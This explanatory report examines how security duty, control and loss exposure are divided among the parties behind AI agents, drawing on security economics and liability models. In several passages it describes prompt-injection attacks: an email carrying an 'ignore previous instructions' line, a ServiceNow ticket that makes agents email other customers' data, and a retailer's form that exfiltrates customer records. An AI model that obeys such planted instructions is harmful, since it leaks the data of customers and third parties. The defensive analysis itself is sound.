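# The mismatch between security responsibility and risk in deployed AI applications

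## The parties behind an AI application and what a mismatch is

An AI application is a software product that relies on an artificial intelligence model, such as a chatbot that answers a shop's customers or an assistant that files expense claims. Several organisations usually share the work of building and running it. One trains the model, others supply the software and connections around it, and another deploys the product for staff or customers who depend on it. When an attacker uses the application for their own ends, or the application causes damage by exceeding its authority, the organisation that could have prevented the security failure is often not the one obliged to prevent it, and yet another party may bear the loss. This report calls that problem a mismatch, and legal and engineering writers discuss parts of it under names such as "responsibility gap" and "accountability fragmentation".

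### The chain of parties

The chain begins with the model developer, the organisation that trains the underlying model and releases it or sells access to it. There are few such developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent AI agents, meaning systems that choose their own steps and use tools to carry out a task. Nearly all 30 relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

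The application developer builds a product around a model by adding instructions, data and tools, but rarely builds everything itself. Platform suppliers provide the business software that the product connects to, such as a company's customer database, and many now also sell kits for building agents. Protocol suppliers maintain the common standards for these connections. The dominant one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Twenty of the 30 agents supported it. Anthropic created MCP and has since given it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026).

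The deployer is the organisation that puts the application into use and decides what data and permissions it gets. The user gives the application its tasks, as an employee or a consumer. A third party is someone the application harms who has no contract with anyone who built or ran it.

A Japanese shopping assistant illustrates most of these roles. OpenAI's *How avatarin built a 24/7 retail agent with GPT‑Realtime* (2026) describes how the start-up avatarin used an OpenAI model to build a sales agent for the home-appliance retailer Yamada Denki. OpenAI is the model developer, avatarin the application developer and Yamada the deployer. The users were the 30,000 shoppers who tried it over two weeks.

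One company can hold several roles. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software industry association BSA, gives the example of a cybersecurity company that develops AI software to monitor network traffic and then runs it on its own systems. OpenAI both trains the model behind its ChatGPT Agent and writes the software around it. Roles can also be hard to separate. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets business customers make their own agents by filling in templates, so these customers are deployers and, in a small way, application developers too. Staufer and colleagues call the resulting agent a joint product and note that neither side fully controls the other's contribution or can see into it.

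The legal literature labels these parties differently. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts a model to a purpose (the application developer above) and "user" for the firm that uses the result (the deployer above). The paper also points out that no party has complete information. Model developers know the limits and typical faults of their models but not what customers will do with them. The firm using the application understands its own use best but may never hear of faults discovered further up the chain.

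### What an agent consists of, and how an attack gets in

Anthropic divides an agent into four components, which helps in working out who can change what. Its example is an agent that submits the receipts from an employee's business trip.

The model developer trains the model, which gives it the general ability to read a photographed receipt, pick out the amount and sort it into a category. Some application developers train the model further, but most parties down the chain can only choose which model to use, and sometimes they can't choose at all. HubSpot's agents, for example, select a model automatically, and it is always one of OpenAI's.

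The harness is the software and instructions around the model that pass it information and carry out or block its actions. In the expenses case, it might contain a rule against submitting a claim without the employee's confirmation. The application developer usually writes the harness, though on agent-building platforms the deployer fills in part of it.

Tools are the services the agent can use, such as e-mail, a calendar or the expenses software. Without them, the agent could read a receipt but not file it. Platform suppliers and other software companies make the tools, the application developer connects them, and the deployer or the user decides which to switch on.

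The environment is where the agent runs and the files, websites and systems it can reach from there. The deployer mostly decides this, or the user does on a private device. The same agent can reach more data, and more is at stake, on a laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

Anthropic argues that a well-trained model does not make up for a careless choice in the other three components. Anthropic sells models and has an interest in drawing attention to everything else, but RAND, a research institute with no model to sell, takes a similar view. Its guide *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* traces most real-world failures to the "glue code" that joins the parts of a system.

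These divisions matter most for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content the AI reads so that the AI acts for the attacker. Suppose someone asks an agent to search their inbox, and one of the e-mails contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address. A vulnerable model might comply, and the attacker would get the messages just by sending an e-mail, without stealing a password or breaking into a computer.

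The underlying weakness, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, is that the system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes direct injection, in which a user types the malicious text into the system, from indirect injection, in which the agent retrieves the text from a web page, a document or a tool's output. The inbox attack is indirect. Responsibility for such attacks is hard to assign, in large part because the victim did nothing unusual. No single party can promise to stop them. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injected instructions and monitors live traffic for attacks, but it describes its combined safeguards as "not a guarantee" and asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they provide.

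### Control, duty and exposure

Someone can be "responsible" for a leaked inbox in several senses. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a paper on safety-critical AI such as medical diagnosis systems, distinguishes four. Role responsibility covers the tasks and obligations that go with a position. Causal responsibility means having helped to bring the event about. Legal liability means having to pay compensation or face a penalty, and moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame. A party can be responsible in one sense but not another. For example, the law can hold a company liable for harm it did not help to cause.

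For security failures, three narrower terms are more useful. Control is a party's practical ability to prevent or limit a failure. Duty is what contract, law or accepted practice obliges a party to do about a risk. Exposure is the share of the loss that falls on a party when a failure occurs, including losses that never reach a court, such as lost customers or the hours a person spends replacing bank cards. Duty is close to role responsibility. Control is only loosely related to causal responsibility, because a party may be able to stop a failure it did not cause. All three come in degrees, and several parties can share each.

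A mismatch is any case where control, duty and exposure fall on different parties. Regulation tends to presume that they fall on the same one. Reed and colleagues write that regulation allocates responsibility on the assumption that a firm can predict the risks its activities create and guard against them. An agent that finds its own way to a goal undermines both parts of that assumption. But not every mismatch is a defect. An insurer takes on exposure with very little control, but it agrees to do so and charges for it. The troublesome mismatches are mostly those that the exposed party did not choose or could not price, and they take three forms.

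One kind of mismatch is a duty without control. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for the human operator who takes the blame for an AI system's outputs but did not create them and may not understand them. The same happens with ordinary software agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) criticises developers who leave security to the model, through ambiguous instructions, or to end users "who cannot fully assess the risks". An employee who must approve each of an agent's actions has a duty, but has hardly any control if the screen shows only a summary of what the agent is about to do.

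Another mismatch is control without exposure, where a party could prevent the loss but would bear little of it, and so may have little reason to spend money on prevention. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports a case close to this. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, tested the agents on ServiceNow, a platform that businesses use to handle support requests. He added a line to a support ticket asking any AI agent that read it to e-mail him sensitive data from somebody else's ticket. The agent that read the ticket called on other agents that had access to customer records and e-mail, and they carried out the request. ServiceNow told Costello that the system was operating "as designed". It updated its documentation, warned customers by e-mail, and left the feature on by default. Customers can change that setting for themselves, so they have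 some control, but only ServiceNow can change it for all of them at once. The data at risk belongs to the customers and the people they serve. ServiceNow could lose business if a leak were bad enough, but others would suffer losses first.

The remaining form of mismatch is a duty that nobody holds. Ryan and colleagues list "unassigned" among the ways in which role responsibility can fail, and the gap often becomes visible only after something has gone wrong. *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes how the model provider then usually blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to its tenant, and the application team cites the limitations of the model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper on autonomous agents, does not settle whether to hold the framework's developers responsible for giving an agent unrestricted access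 to a computer, or the model provider for training a model that was open to manipulation. The difficulty is partly technical because some risks, as Reed and colleagues note, come from the interaction between components and appear only once the whole system is in use. Each supplier can test its own part and find nothing wrong, and unless a contract or a rule names someone to test the combination, quite possibly no one will.

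### Assurance

Anyone with a duty to secure a system, and anyone thinking of buying it, needs a way to tell whether it is secure enough for its use. Tests, audits and documentation provide evidence of this, which is called assurance. Ryan and colleagues explain that in older safety-critical industries, where assurance is well developed, manufacturers and operators typically prepare an assurance case. This is a reasoned justification that a system is acceptably safe in a defined context, backed by evidence of testing and of controls on its operation. A regulator or other outsider may then have to scrutinise it. After an accident, the assurance case can also help to show that its owner took reasonable care, so assurance can reduce a party's legal exposure as well as the risk itself.

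This security work costs money because it takes skill and does not transfer well from one system to the next. Somebody has to identify the risks, attack the system to find weaknesses, fix them, record the results and pay an outsider to check them. A new tool or a wider permission can make earlier tests out of date. Staufer and colleagues stress that an agent's risk depends on its tools and autonomy in a particular deployment, and warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers and regulators false assurance. A retailer that builds an assistant on a thoroughly tested model still knows rather little about the assistant itself.

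Companies publish little at present about how their AI agents are tested. Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 of their 30 agents, and no published results of internal safety tests for 25. These figures count only disclosures, and some companies will have tested more than they publish. But buyers cannot rely on tests they never hear about. Published results are also difficult to compare because, according to Anthropic, each company measures resistance to prompt injection by its own methods and nobody independently verifies the results.

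### A retailer's assistant

In a hypothetical example, a retailer subscribes to a customer-service assistant from a software company, which built it on a model it buys from a model developer. The assistant connects to the platform where the retailer keeps its customer records. It can look up orders, send e-mails and issue refunds. Shoppers chat with it, and the retailer's service staff use it to handle written requests.

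An attacker fills in the retailer's public returns form. The attacker gives a complaint about a kettle as the reason, then adds a line telling any AI system that handles the form to collect the names, addresses and order histories of recent customers and email them to a specified address. When an employee asks the assistant to clear the morning's returns, it reads the form, treats the line as an instruction and sends the records.

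Salesforce, which sells customer-records software, advertises agents that change account details by connecting directly to customer records, and DeepL markets one that checks a refund against company policy and then carries it out. *Retailers tamp down shadow AI but struggle to oversee agentic sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports that the use of agents in retail is growing rapidly and that companies struggle to keep track of them. Similar attacks have already been demonstrated. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) describes how the security company Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent on Microsoft's Copilot Studio and got it to hand over complete customer records. Microsoft then blocked that particular attack. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes the ForcedLeak attack, in which a hidden instruction was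 placed in a public web form and took effect when an employee asked the agent to process the entry. Both attacks were demonstrations by companies that sell protection against them, and no real customer lost data, but they show that the method works on products that businesses buy.

Several parties could have prevented the retailer's leak or made it smaller, and they are not the ones who lose most directly.

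| Party | What it could have done | What it stands to lose at first |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist instructions hidden in forms | Little, beyond some reputation |
| Platform supplier | Block agents from sending data to unknown addresses | Little, unless customers leave |
| Application developer | Make the harness demand approval before any e-mail containing records goes out | The retailer's business, perhaps that of others |
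| Retailer (deployer) | Limit the assistant to the one order in question, or switch off its e-mail | The cost of investigating and telling customers, lost trade, possible claims |
| Service staff (users) | Refuse the e-mail, if the assistant had asked | Possibly blame at work |
| Customers in the records | Nothing | Privacy, and perhaps money through fraud |
| Third parties | Nothing | The same as the customers |

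The third parties here are people such as the recipient of a birthday present, whose name and address are in the records only because a friend ordered it.

The precautions in the table differ in strength. Better training makes the attack less likely to succeed but does not rule it out, whereas removing the assistant's ability to send e-mail prevents it from leaking records by e-mail, whatever instructions the form contains. Each restriction also takes away some of the convenience for which the retailer bought the assistant. Salesforce faced this objection over PipeLeak, a similar flaw that also worked through public forms. TechTarget's *News brief* (2026) reports that the company addressed the flaw but emphasised settings that put a human in the loop, which critics thought defeated the purpose of an autonomous agent. Whether any of the parties to the retailer's leak had a duty to take these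 precautions depends on the contracts between them and on the law.

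## Why the party able to prevent a loss may have little reason to

Four companies could have prevented or reduced the retailer's leak, but two of them, the model developer and the platform supplier, had little to lose from it. Computer security had this problem long before AI applications existed. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as weak technology does. He thought trouble was likely wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. Anderson recalled in *Security Economics* (2012) that many people date the study of security economics from the 2001 paper.

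### Losses that fall on someone else

An externality is a side effect of one party's activity that falls on others, such as air pollution. According to *Information Security Economics*, a survey of the field, Camp and Wolfram applied the idea to computer security in 2000. Someone who connects an insecure computer to the internet suffers only part of the resulting harm, much like someone who burns coal. Anderson, following the economist Hal Varian, observed that people might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using that computer against Amazon or Microsoft. In the retailer's leak, the clearest externality is the harm to the person who was sent a birthday present, who had no dealings with anyone who chose the assistant's permissions.

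Suppose a precaution costs C and reduces the total expected loss across all parties by L. The precaution is worth taking whenever C is less than L. But a party that bears a share s of the loss and considers only its own finances will take it only when C is less than s × L. If the cost falls between s × L and L, the precaution is worth taking, but that party will not pay for it.

### A worked example

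Suppose a vendor (here an application developer) sells an AI assistant to 1,000 businesses. Each expects to lose $2,000 a year to attacks on the assistant, so together they expect to lose $2 million. A central fix to the harness would cost the vendor $500,000 a year and prevent 80% of the losses, or $1.6 million. But if the vendor bears only 10% of the losses, through refunds and cancelled subscriptions, the fix saves it only $160,000 a year, so it does not act. The fix would pay for itself only if the vendor bore more than 31.25% of the losses ($500,000 divided by $1.6 million).

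The customers cannot make up for this. Each could install its own control, but that would cost $1,500 and reduce its loss by only $1,000. Installing the control would not be worthwhile even if the customer bore the whole loss.

The vendor is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given loss most cheaply. It spends about 31 cents to prevent a dollar of loss, whereas a customer spends $1.50. Lawyers usually credit the concept of the least-cost avoider to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Anderson and Moore wrote in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) that legal theorists had long known that liability should go to the party that can best manage the risk. On that principle, the vendor should bear all the liability.

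Making the vendor compensate customers creates a different problem if customers can also prevent losses. Suppose each customer faces a further loss because its employees give the assistant wider permissions than it needs, which the vendor cannot prevent. A yearly review of permissions costs the customer $200 and reduces the loss by $500. A customer that bears the loss carries out the review. If the vendor must compensate it in full, the review saves the customer nothing, so the customer stops doing it. Across all 1,000 customers, this saves $200,000 in review costs but causes $500,000 of avoidable loss. Economists call this moral hazard: people take less care when somebody else bears the loss and cannot easily observe how careful they are.

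Both sides will therefore take their precautions only if each bears some of the loss. If one split applied to every loss, the vendor would have to bear more than 31.25% and the customer more than 40%, so any vendor share between 31.25% and 60% would work. A contract could instead divide losses by cause and charge each side in full for the losses it could have prevented. That gives stronger incentives, but someone then has to establish the cause of every incident.

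### British and American cash machines

The best-known evidence that bearing losses changes behaviour comes from banking. American banks had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, Anderson wrote, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. Anderson and Moore attribute the British result to moral hazard: bank staff grew lazy because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

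An earlier survey, Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), explains how carelessness could persist. British banks told customers who complained that they were lying or mistaken, or that friends or relatives had robbed them. Since the banks kept no central record of complaints, they could not see patterns of fraud. Some of the thieves were bank employees, who usually withdrew the money near the victim's home. The banks took this as a sign that customers had been careless with their cards, so thefts by their own staff made them more confident in their systems. The American rule invited some false claims, but these cost the average bank only an estimated $15,000 a year. That figure does not show whether refunds also made customers less careful with their cards.

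The survey is quite strong evidence of how the failures happened, because Anderson interviewed former bank employees and criminals, studied victims' statements and drew on experience of designing security equipment for banks. It is much weaker as a comparison between countries. Anderson did the research as an expert adviser to hundreds of customers who were suing British banks, and the 2001 paper gives no totals for fraud or security spending on either side. Even the British error rate was disputed. A government minister put it at no more than two in three million transactions, later estimates during the litigation rose to one in 34,000, and Anderson guessed one in 10,000. Some American banks were careless too. At least 1,000 processed their own transactions, but only 300 of these processing centres had installed the recommended device for protecting secret keys by late 1990.

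The legal difference was also less clear than the usual account suggests, because in a group action in May 1993 the British banks formally admitted that they bore the burden of proof. The main difference was in how banks treated complaints in practice. The comparison makes it plausible that a party with little exposure becomes careless, but it cannot show how much fraud a change in liability would prevent.

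### Why customers do not simply pay for the fix

In the worked example, the central fix costs $500 per customer and prevents $1,600 of loss. The customer would bear $1,440 of that loss and the vendor $160. The vendor could make the fix, raise its price by $600 and leave both sides better off. But customers will pay the extra $600 only if they can tell a vendor that has made the fix from one that only claims to have made it.

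Anderson uses the economist George Akerlof's used-car market to explain what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. Nobody with a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price drops to $1,000 once buyers notice. According to Anderson and Moore, software buyers are in the same position. They have no reason to trust a vendor's claims about security, so they won't pay more for security, and vendors have little reason to invest in it. Often, the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is either.

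Independent evaluation, the usual answer, can have the same kind of incentive problem. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated products that it intended to rely on. Under the international scheme that followed, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, which encouraged vendors to look for the one who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over such evaluations and did not find the scheme satisfactory in any of them. That is a small sample, and disputed cases are likely to be the worst ones.

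Vendors also have a reason to postpone security work even when they know how to do it. A software platform becomes more valuable as more people use it and more companies build products for it, so early success matters. Strict security makes those products harder to build. Anderson argued that in such a market it can be rational to ship early and fix the product by the third version. Platforms for building agents compete for outside developers in a similar way, so their vendors probably have the same reason to delay.

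### When several parties could each help

Each precaution in the worked example belonged to one party, but often several parties can reduce the same risk and each would prefer the others to do it. Benefiting from others' effort without contributing is called free riding. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses how it depends on which of three patterns describes the way the parties' efforts combine. Each party in the model weighs the value it gets from a working system against the effort it must put in. Varian had programmers and system administrators in mind, but all three patterns have counterparts in AI applications.

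| How efforts combine | Counterpart in an AI application | Result if each party pursues its own interest |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort: reliability depends on the sum | Model training and checks in the harness each stop some injected instructions | The party with the highest benefit relative to its cost does all the work |
| Weakest link: reliability depends on the lowest effort | An attacker needs only one badly guarded tool | Nobody does more than the party with the lowest benefit relative to its cost |
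| Best shot: reliability depends on the highest effort | Taking away an agent's e-mail access stops leaks by e-mail | One party acts, as with total effort |

In the total-effort case, the party that does the work does too little, because it ignores the benefit to the others. It may also be the wrong party. A retailer with a lot to lose might pay heavily to screen every form, while a model developer that could do it more cheaply has too little at stake to bother. If the others can see what the first party has done before they choose, the first party does best to contribute nothing, unless it has much more at stake than they do. Reliability is then never higher, and sometimes lower, than if everyone chose at the same time. Model developers generally go first, since others build on a finished model.

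Varian's analysis supports the least-cost avoider rule when security depends on the parties' total effort. In that case, fining the party with the lowest cost of prevention an amount equal to the others' losses produces the best level of effort. But Varian, citing the legal economist Steven Shavell, notes that the rule is correct only in rather special circumstances. It fails in the weakest-link case, where the lowest effort decides the outcome. A party that receives full compensation makes no effort, so everyone else's effort is wasted.

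For that case Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of due care and any party that falls below it pays for the others' losses. If everyone else meets the standard, each party's best choice is to meet it too. The model assumes that the court knows the right standard, a condition that is hard to meet for AI agents because their tools and defences change quickly.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Shavell to argue that where several parties can each reduce a harm, shielding any of them from liability encourages that party to under-invest in prevention. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the faulty memory layer behind the error is not. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes dividing liability by type of risk. For instance, an agent's provider would answer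 for actions outside the agent's authorised scope, and an account holder for knowingly overriding required warnings. The paper acknowledges that its formal model does not lead to a single liability rule.

*The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (2014) argues that making each party pay in proportion to its contribution to the harm may itself encourage free riding or wasteful efforts to gain at the others' expense, depending on the kind of precaution involved. So a reason to make several parties liable is not enough to determine how large each share should be.

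Deployers can free-ride on one another as well. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a deployer that checks an agent's work thoroughly produces tools, precedents and knowledge that help all the others, but pays the whole cost itself. All of them therefore check too little. In the paper's model, checking disappears as the share of the harm that deployers must bear falls to zero.

### Rules that apply to only one party

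A regulator might respond by requiring a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can make matters worse if it applies only to companies further down the chain. The paper analyzes a game between a regulator, a "generalist" that creates a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it. The latter two correspond roughly to the model developer and the application developer. The regulator first announces a minimum for one or both companies, with penalties strict enough to ensure compliance. The two companies then agree how to share revenue. Next, the generalist chooses how safe to make the technology, and the specialist decides whether to make it safer. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

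In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety, and the cost of each company's contribution rises with its square. If b₀ is the level the generalist reaches, b₁ the final level and d the generalist's share of revenue, and if the remaining constants equal one, their profits are:

- Generalist: d × b₁ − b₀²
- Specialist: (1 − d) × b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

With an even split and no regulation, the generalist raises safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.50, and each makes a profit of 0.1875. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49. The generalist can then stop investing, because the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist's profit falls to 0.0049, the generalist's rises to 0.245, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also work through the same minimum with a renegotiated split, and safety again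 falls to 0.49.

A weaker rule can reduce safety further. If the split stays even, a minimum of 0.40 reduces safety to 0.40. A minimum below 0.375 doesn't reduce safety, because the generalist then earns more by investing as before.

Laufer and colleagues prove that this version of the game always has some weak minimum of this kind, as long as neither company takes all the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. Setting minimums for both companies can even benefit both of them. With minimums of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each company earns 0.25. The companies would like to agree to this without a regulator, but the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised, so its promise isn't credible without regulation.

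The result depends on several assumptions. One company's safety work must be able to replace the other's, so that the specialist can make up for what the generalist leaves out. In practice, an application developer can add checks to the harness but may be unable to retrain the model. Revenue must also rise with safety. If buyers cannot observe security and pay nothing extra for it, neither company has a commercial reason to provide it, so a weak rule would displace little voluntary effort. The quadratic costs are a simplification, although the authors expect the proof to extend to a wider family of cost functions. They also found that weak rules could backfire in simulations where companies chose performance as well as safety.

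*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about minimum standards. In its economic model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents directly harm only the firms, but the provider still has a reason to invest because it can negotiate higher fees for a safer model.

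The provider may still invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit it creates. If it charges a subscription fee and bargaining gives it half the gains, and if the benefit of its training to the firms grows with the square root of the amount of data, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. This applies when the firms also do some safety training themselves. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit.

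In Tsoy's model, minimum standards on either the provider or the firms never reduce safety, though strict ones may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the contrast with Laufer and colleagues to their stylised quadratic costs and their lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters, because Laufer's generalist has already secured its share of revenue when it cuts its investment, whereas Tsoy's provider still has to negotiate its fee and receives less for a less safe model. Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on whether prices can respond to a model developer's security work.

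In the worked example, moving more of the loss to the vendor was enough to bring about the fix. Tsoy's analysis of liability seems at first to contradict this. If a regulator transfers part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety does not change. Adding new liability does increase investment, as long as better training can prevent most of the accidents.

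In Tsoy's analysis, firms know how safe the AI model is and can pay for improvements. In this part of the analysis, the provider can also bargain over how much safety work each firm does. Under these conditions, the companies reach the same level of safety however they divide the losses. The analysis also assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as companies collect more training data, which suits ordinary errors better than attackers who adapt to each defence. Who bears the loss matters more when buyers cannot judge security or when the people harmed have no part in the bargain. For example, the retailer's shoppers could not inspect the assistant, and the recipient of the birthday present did not know the assistant existed.

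## The case that model and protocol makers should carry more of the duty

When the people an attack could harm can neither protect themselves nor bargain for protection, one answer is to place more of the duty on the model developers and protocol suppliers whose work everyone else builds on. Security agencies in several countries took a similar position on ordinary software in 2023. In 2025, most members of a large expert panel leaned toward the same position on AI.

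### The argument for acting upstream

A weakness in a widely used model affects every application that relies on it. If the model's developer runs it on its own computers and sells access, it can retrain the model or add a filter, and every customer benefits, including small companies with no security staff. If the developer doesn't fix the weakness, thousands of application developers and deployers must each discover it and work around it, and some will not. Fixing the model can avoid a great deal of duplicated work because just three companies supply the models behind nearly all prominent agents.

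A safer protocol could also spare developers repeated work. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 102 publicly catalogued flaws in MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools through the protocol. Researchers found 95 of them in 2025. Trend Micro blames the protocol's design for a risk of command injection, in which an attacker tricks a program into running the attacker's commands. Engineers dispute whether the fault lies in the protocol or in the servers, but if a safer protocol could rule out the mistake, each server's author would no longer have to avoid it separately.

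However, upstream fixes do not always reach everyone automatically. A new protocol version protects only the tools whose authors adopt it, and a developer that has published a model for download cannot change the copies on other people's computers.

Makers also choose the defaults. Many customers never change them, because they don't know about the settings or assume the supplier had a good reason for them. When ServiceNow left on the feature that let one agent call on others, each customer had to learn of the risk and change the setting. If a supplier restricts permissions by default, only customers who want wider permissions have to change the settings, and they already know what they want.

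Another reason to give model developers more of the duty is that they know more about attacks. A developer knows which attacks succeeded in its tests and can watch for attacks on many customers at once, whereas a retailer sees only the attacks on itself. This is a good reason to make the developer test the model and tell customers the results, but a weaker reason to make it judge whether a particular retailer should let an assistant send e-mail.

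Users have the least power. They cannot retrain the model, rewrite the harness or negotiate the terms of service, yet suppliers sometimes treat a successful attack as the user's mistake. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) says that AI vendors often classify attacks on their systems as "social engineering" or user misuse, not as security vulnerabilities. The article accepts that this may be technically defensible but argues that it is increasingly untenable now that AI is part of browsers, programming tools and office work. The label matters because vendors are expected to fix vulnerabilities but can respond to misuse with advice. It also fits the retailer's leak poorly, since the employee was using the assistant normally.

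### Secure by design, from 2023 to 2026

The Biden administration made the same argument about software in general in its National Cybersecurity Strategy, published in March 2023. The strategy proposed shifting responsibility away from individuals, small businesses and local governments and towards the organisations best placed to reduce the risk. It also called for a law to make software companies liable for failing to take reasonable precautions.

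A month later, as the trade site CISO2CISO recounts, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and international partners including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued joint guidance on software that is "secure by design". Under this approach, manufacturers remove preventable flaws before a product goes on sale and ship it with the protections already on. A router maker, for example, would give every router its own password instead of printing a warning to change the default one. In guidelines published in November 2023, the British and American agencies extended the idea to AI, asking providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain.

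CISA then turned its software guidance into a pledge. It announced the first signatures on 8 May 2024, according to ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program*, and GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA’s Secure-by-Design Pledge* lists Microsoft and Google among the signatories. Companies that sign CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* promise to work in good faith towards a set of goals over the following year and should publish their progress. CISA encourages those that make no measurable progress to tell it what they tried. The pledge has no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment. CISA had wanted firmer commitments, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry executives resisted because they worried the agency was in effect trying to regulate software security.

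The programme lost momentum after the change of administration in 2025. Congress had not passed the liability law when Biden left office. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the secure-by-design work, resigned that April, as Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported. The same article describes how CISA nearly ended its support for the CVE Program, the worldwide catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but reversed course within hours.

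CISA had lost about a third of its staff by February 2026, according to *US cybersecurity agency CISA reportedly in dire shape amid Trump cuts* (Whittaker, 2026). The White House budget for 2027 would cut a further $707 million from the agency, according to *New Trump Administration Budget Cuts $707M from CISA Funding* (Alger, 2026). But Nicholas Andersen, a senior official, says the agency remains highly functional, SC Media reports in *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says*. The decline extends beyond CISA. CSC 2.0 (2026), a project that tracks the recommendations of a congressional commission on cyber policy, found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations the government had fully implemented no longer counted as fully implemented.

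In the United States, secure by design seems to survive mainly as published advice and voluntary promises. This doesn't refute the argument for it, because companies that would have to pay to meet a duty had strong reason to oppose one, and a pledge without penalties did little to change their incentives.

The analogy with software is limited, however, because secure by design works best against flaws that engineers already know how to eliminate. In SQL injection, an older attack, the attacker types database commands into a web form. The attack fails if the program sends its commands and the customer's data to the database separately. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix. Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer who writes as ekr (2026), says in a draft on AI security policy that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely, and he treats any third-party input as potentially malicious.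 A model developer therefore cannot yet eliminate prompt injection the way a router maker can eliminate a default password.

### What a panel of 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence of expert opinion. The study surveyed 272 people from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran monthly from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

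Panellists needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. Many volunteered or were recruited through colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may worry about AI more than other experts do. Of those who named their type of employer, about 45% worked at universities and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies, so few panellists came from the group to which the panel assigned the heaviest duty. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but did not influence data collection or analysis. Banks deploy AI, however, and would gain if more of the duty fell on their suppliers.

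The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. Panellists rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and between 34 and 163 people did so for each. They considered seven kinds of party:

- developers of general-purpose AI, who are the model developers
- developers of specialised AI, roughly the application developers
- deployers
- infrastructure providers, who supply computing power, cloud services or data
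- governance actors, such as governments, regulators and standards bodies
- users
- affected stakeholders, meaning people whom AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly

Protocol suppliers do not appear on the list, so the study offers no direct evidence about who should secure MCP.

Panellists rated each party's vulnerability to each risk, and its responsibility for that risk, on five-point scales. Vulnerability ran from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable) and covered how much the party depends on AI systems and how badly it would suffer if the risk materialised. Responsibility ran from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible) and covered whether the party ought to lead efforts against the risk, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm.

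The responsibility ratings are hard to use in an argument about duty because a panellist could give model developers a 5 for any of three reasons: they ought to act, they are able to, or they helped to create the problem. The single rating mixes duty with control, so the study cannot show that the party with the most control should also have the most duty. Saeri and colleagues list the lack of separate questions as a limitation.

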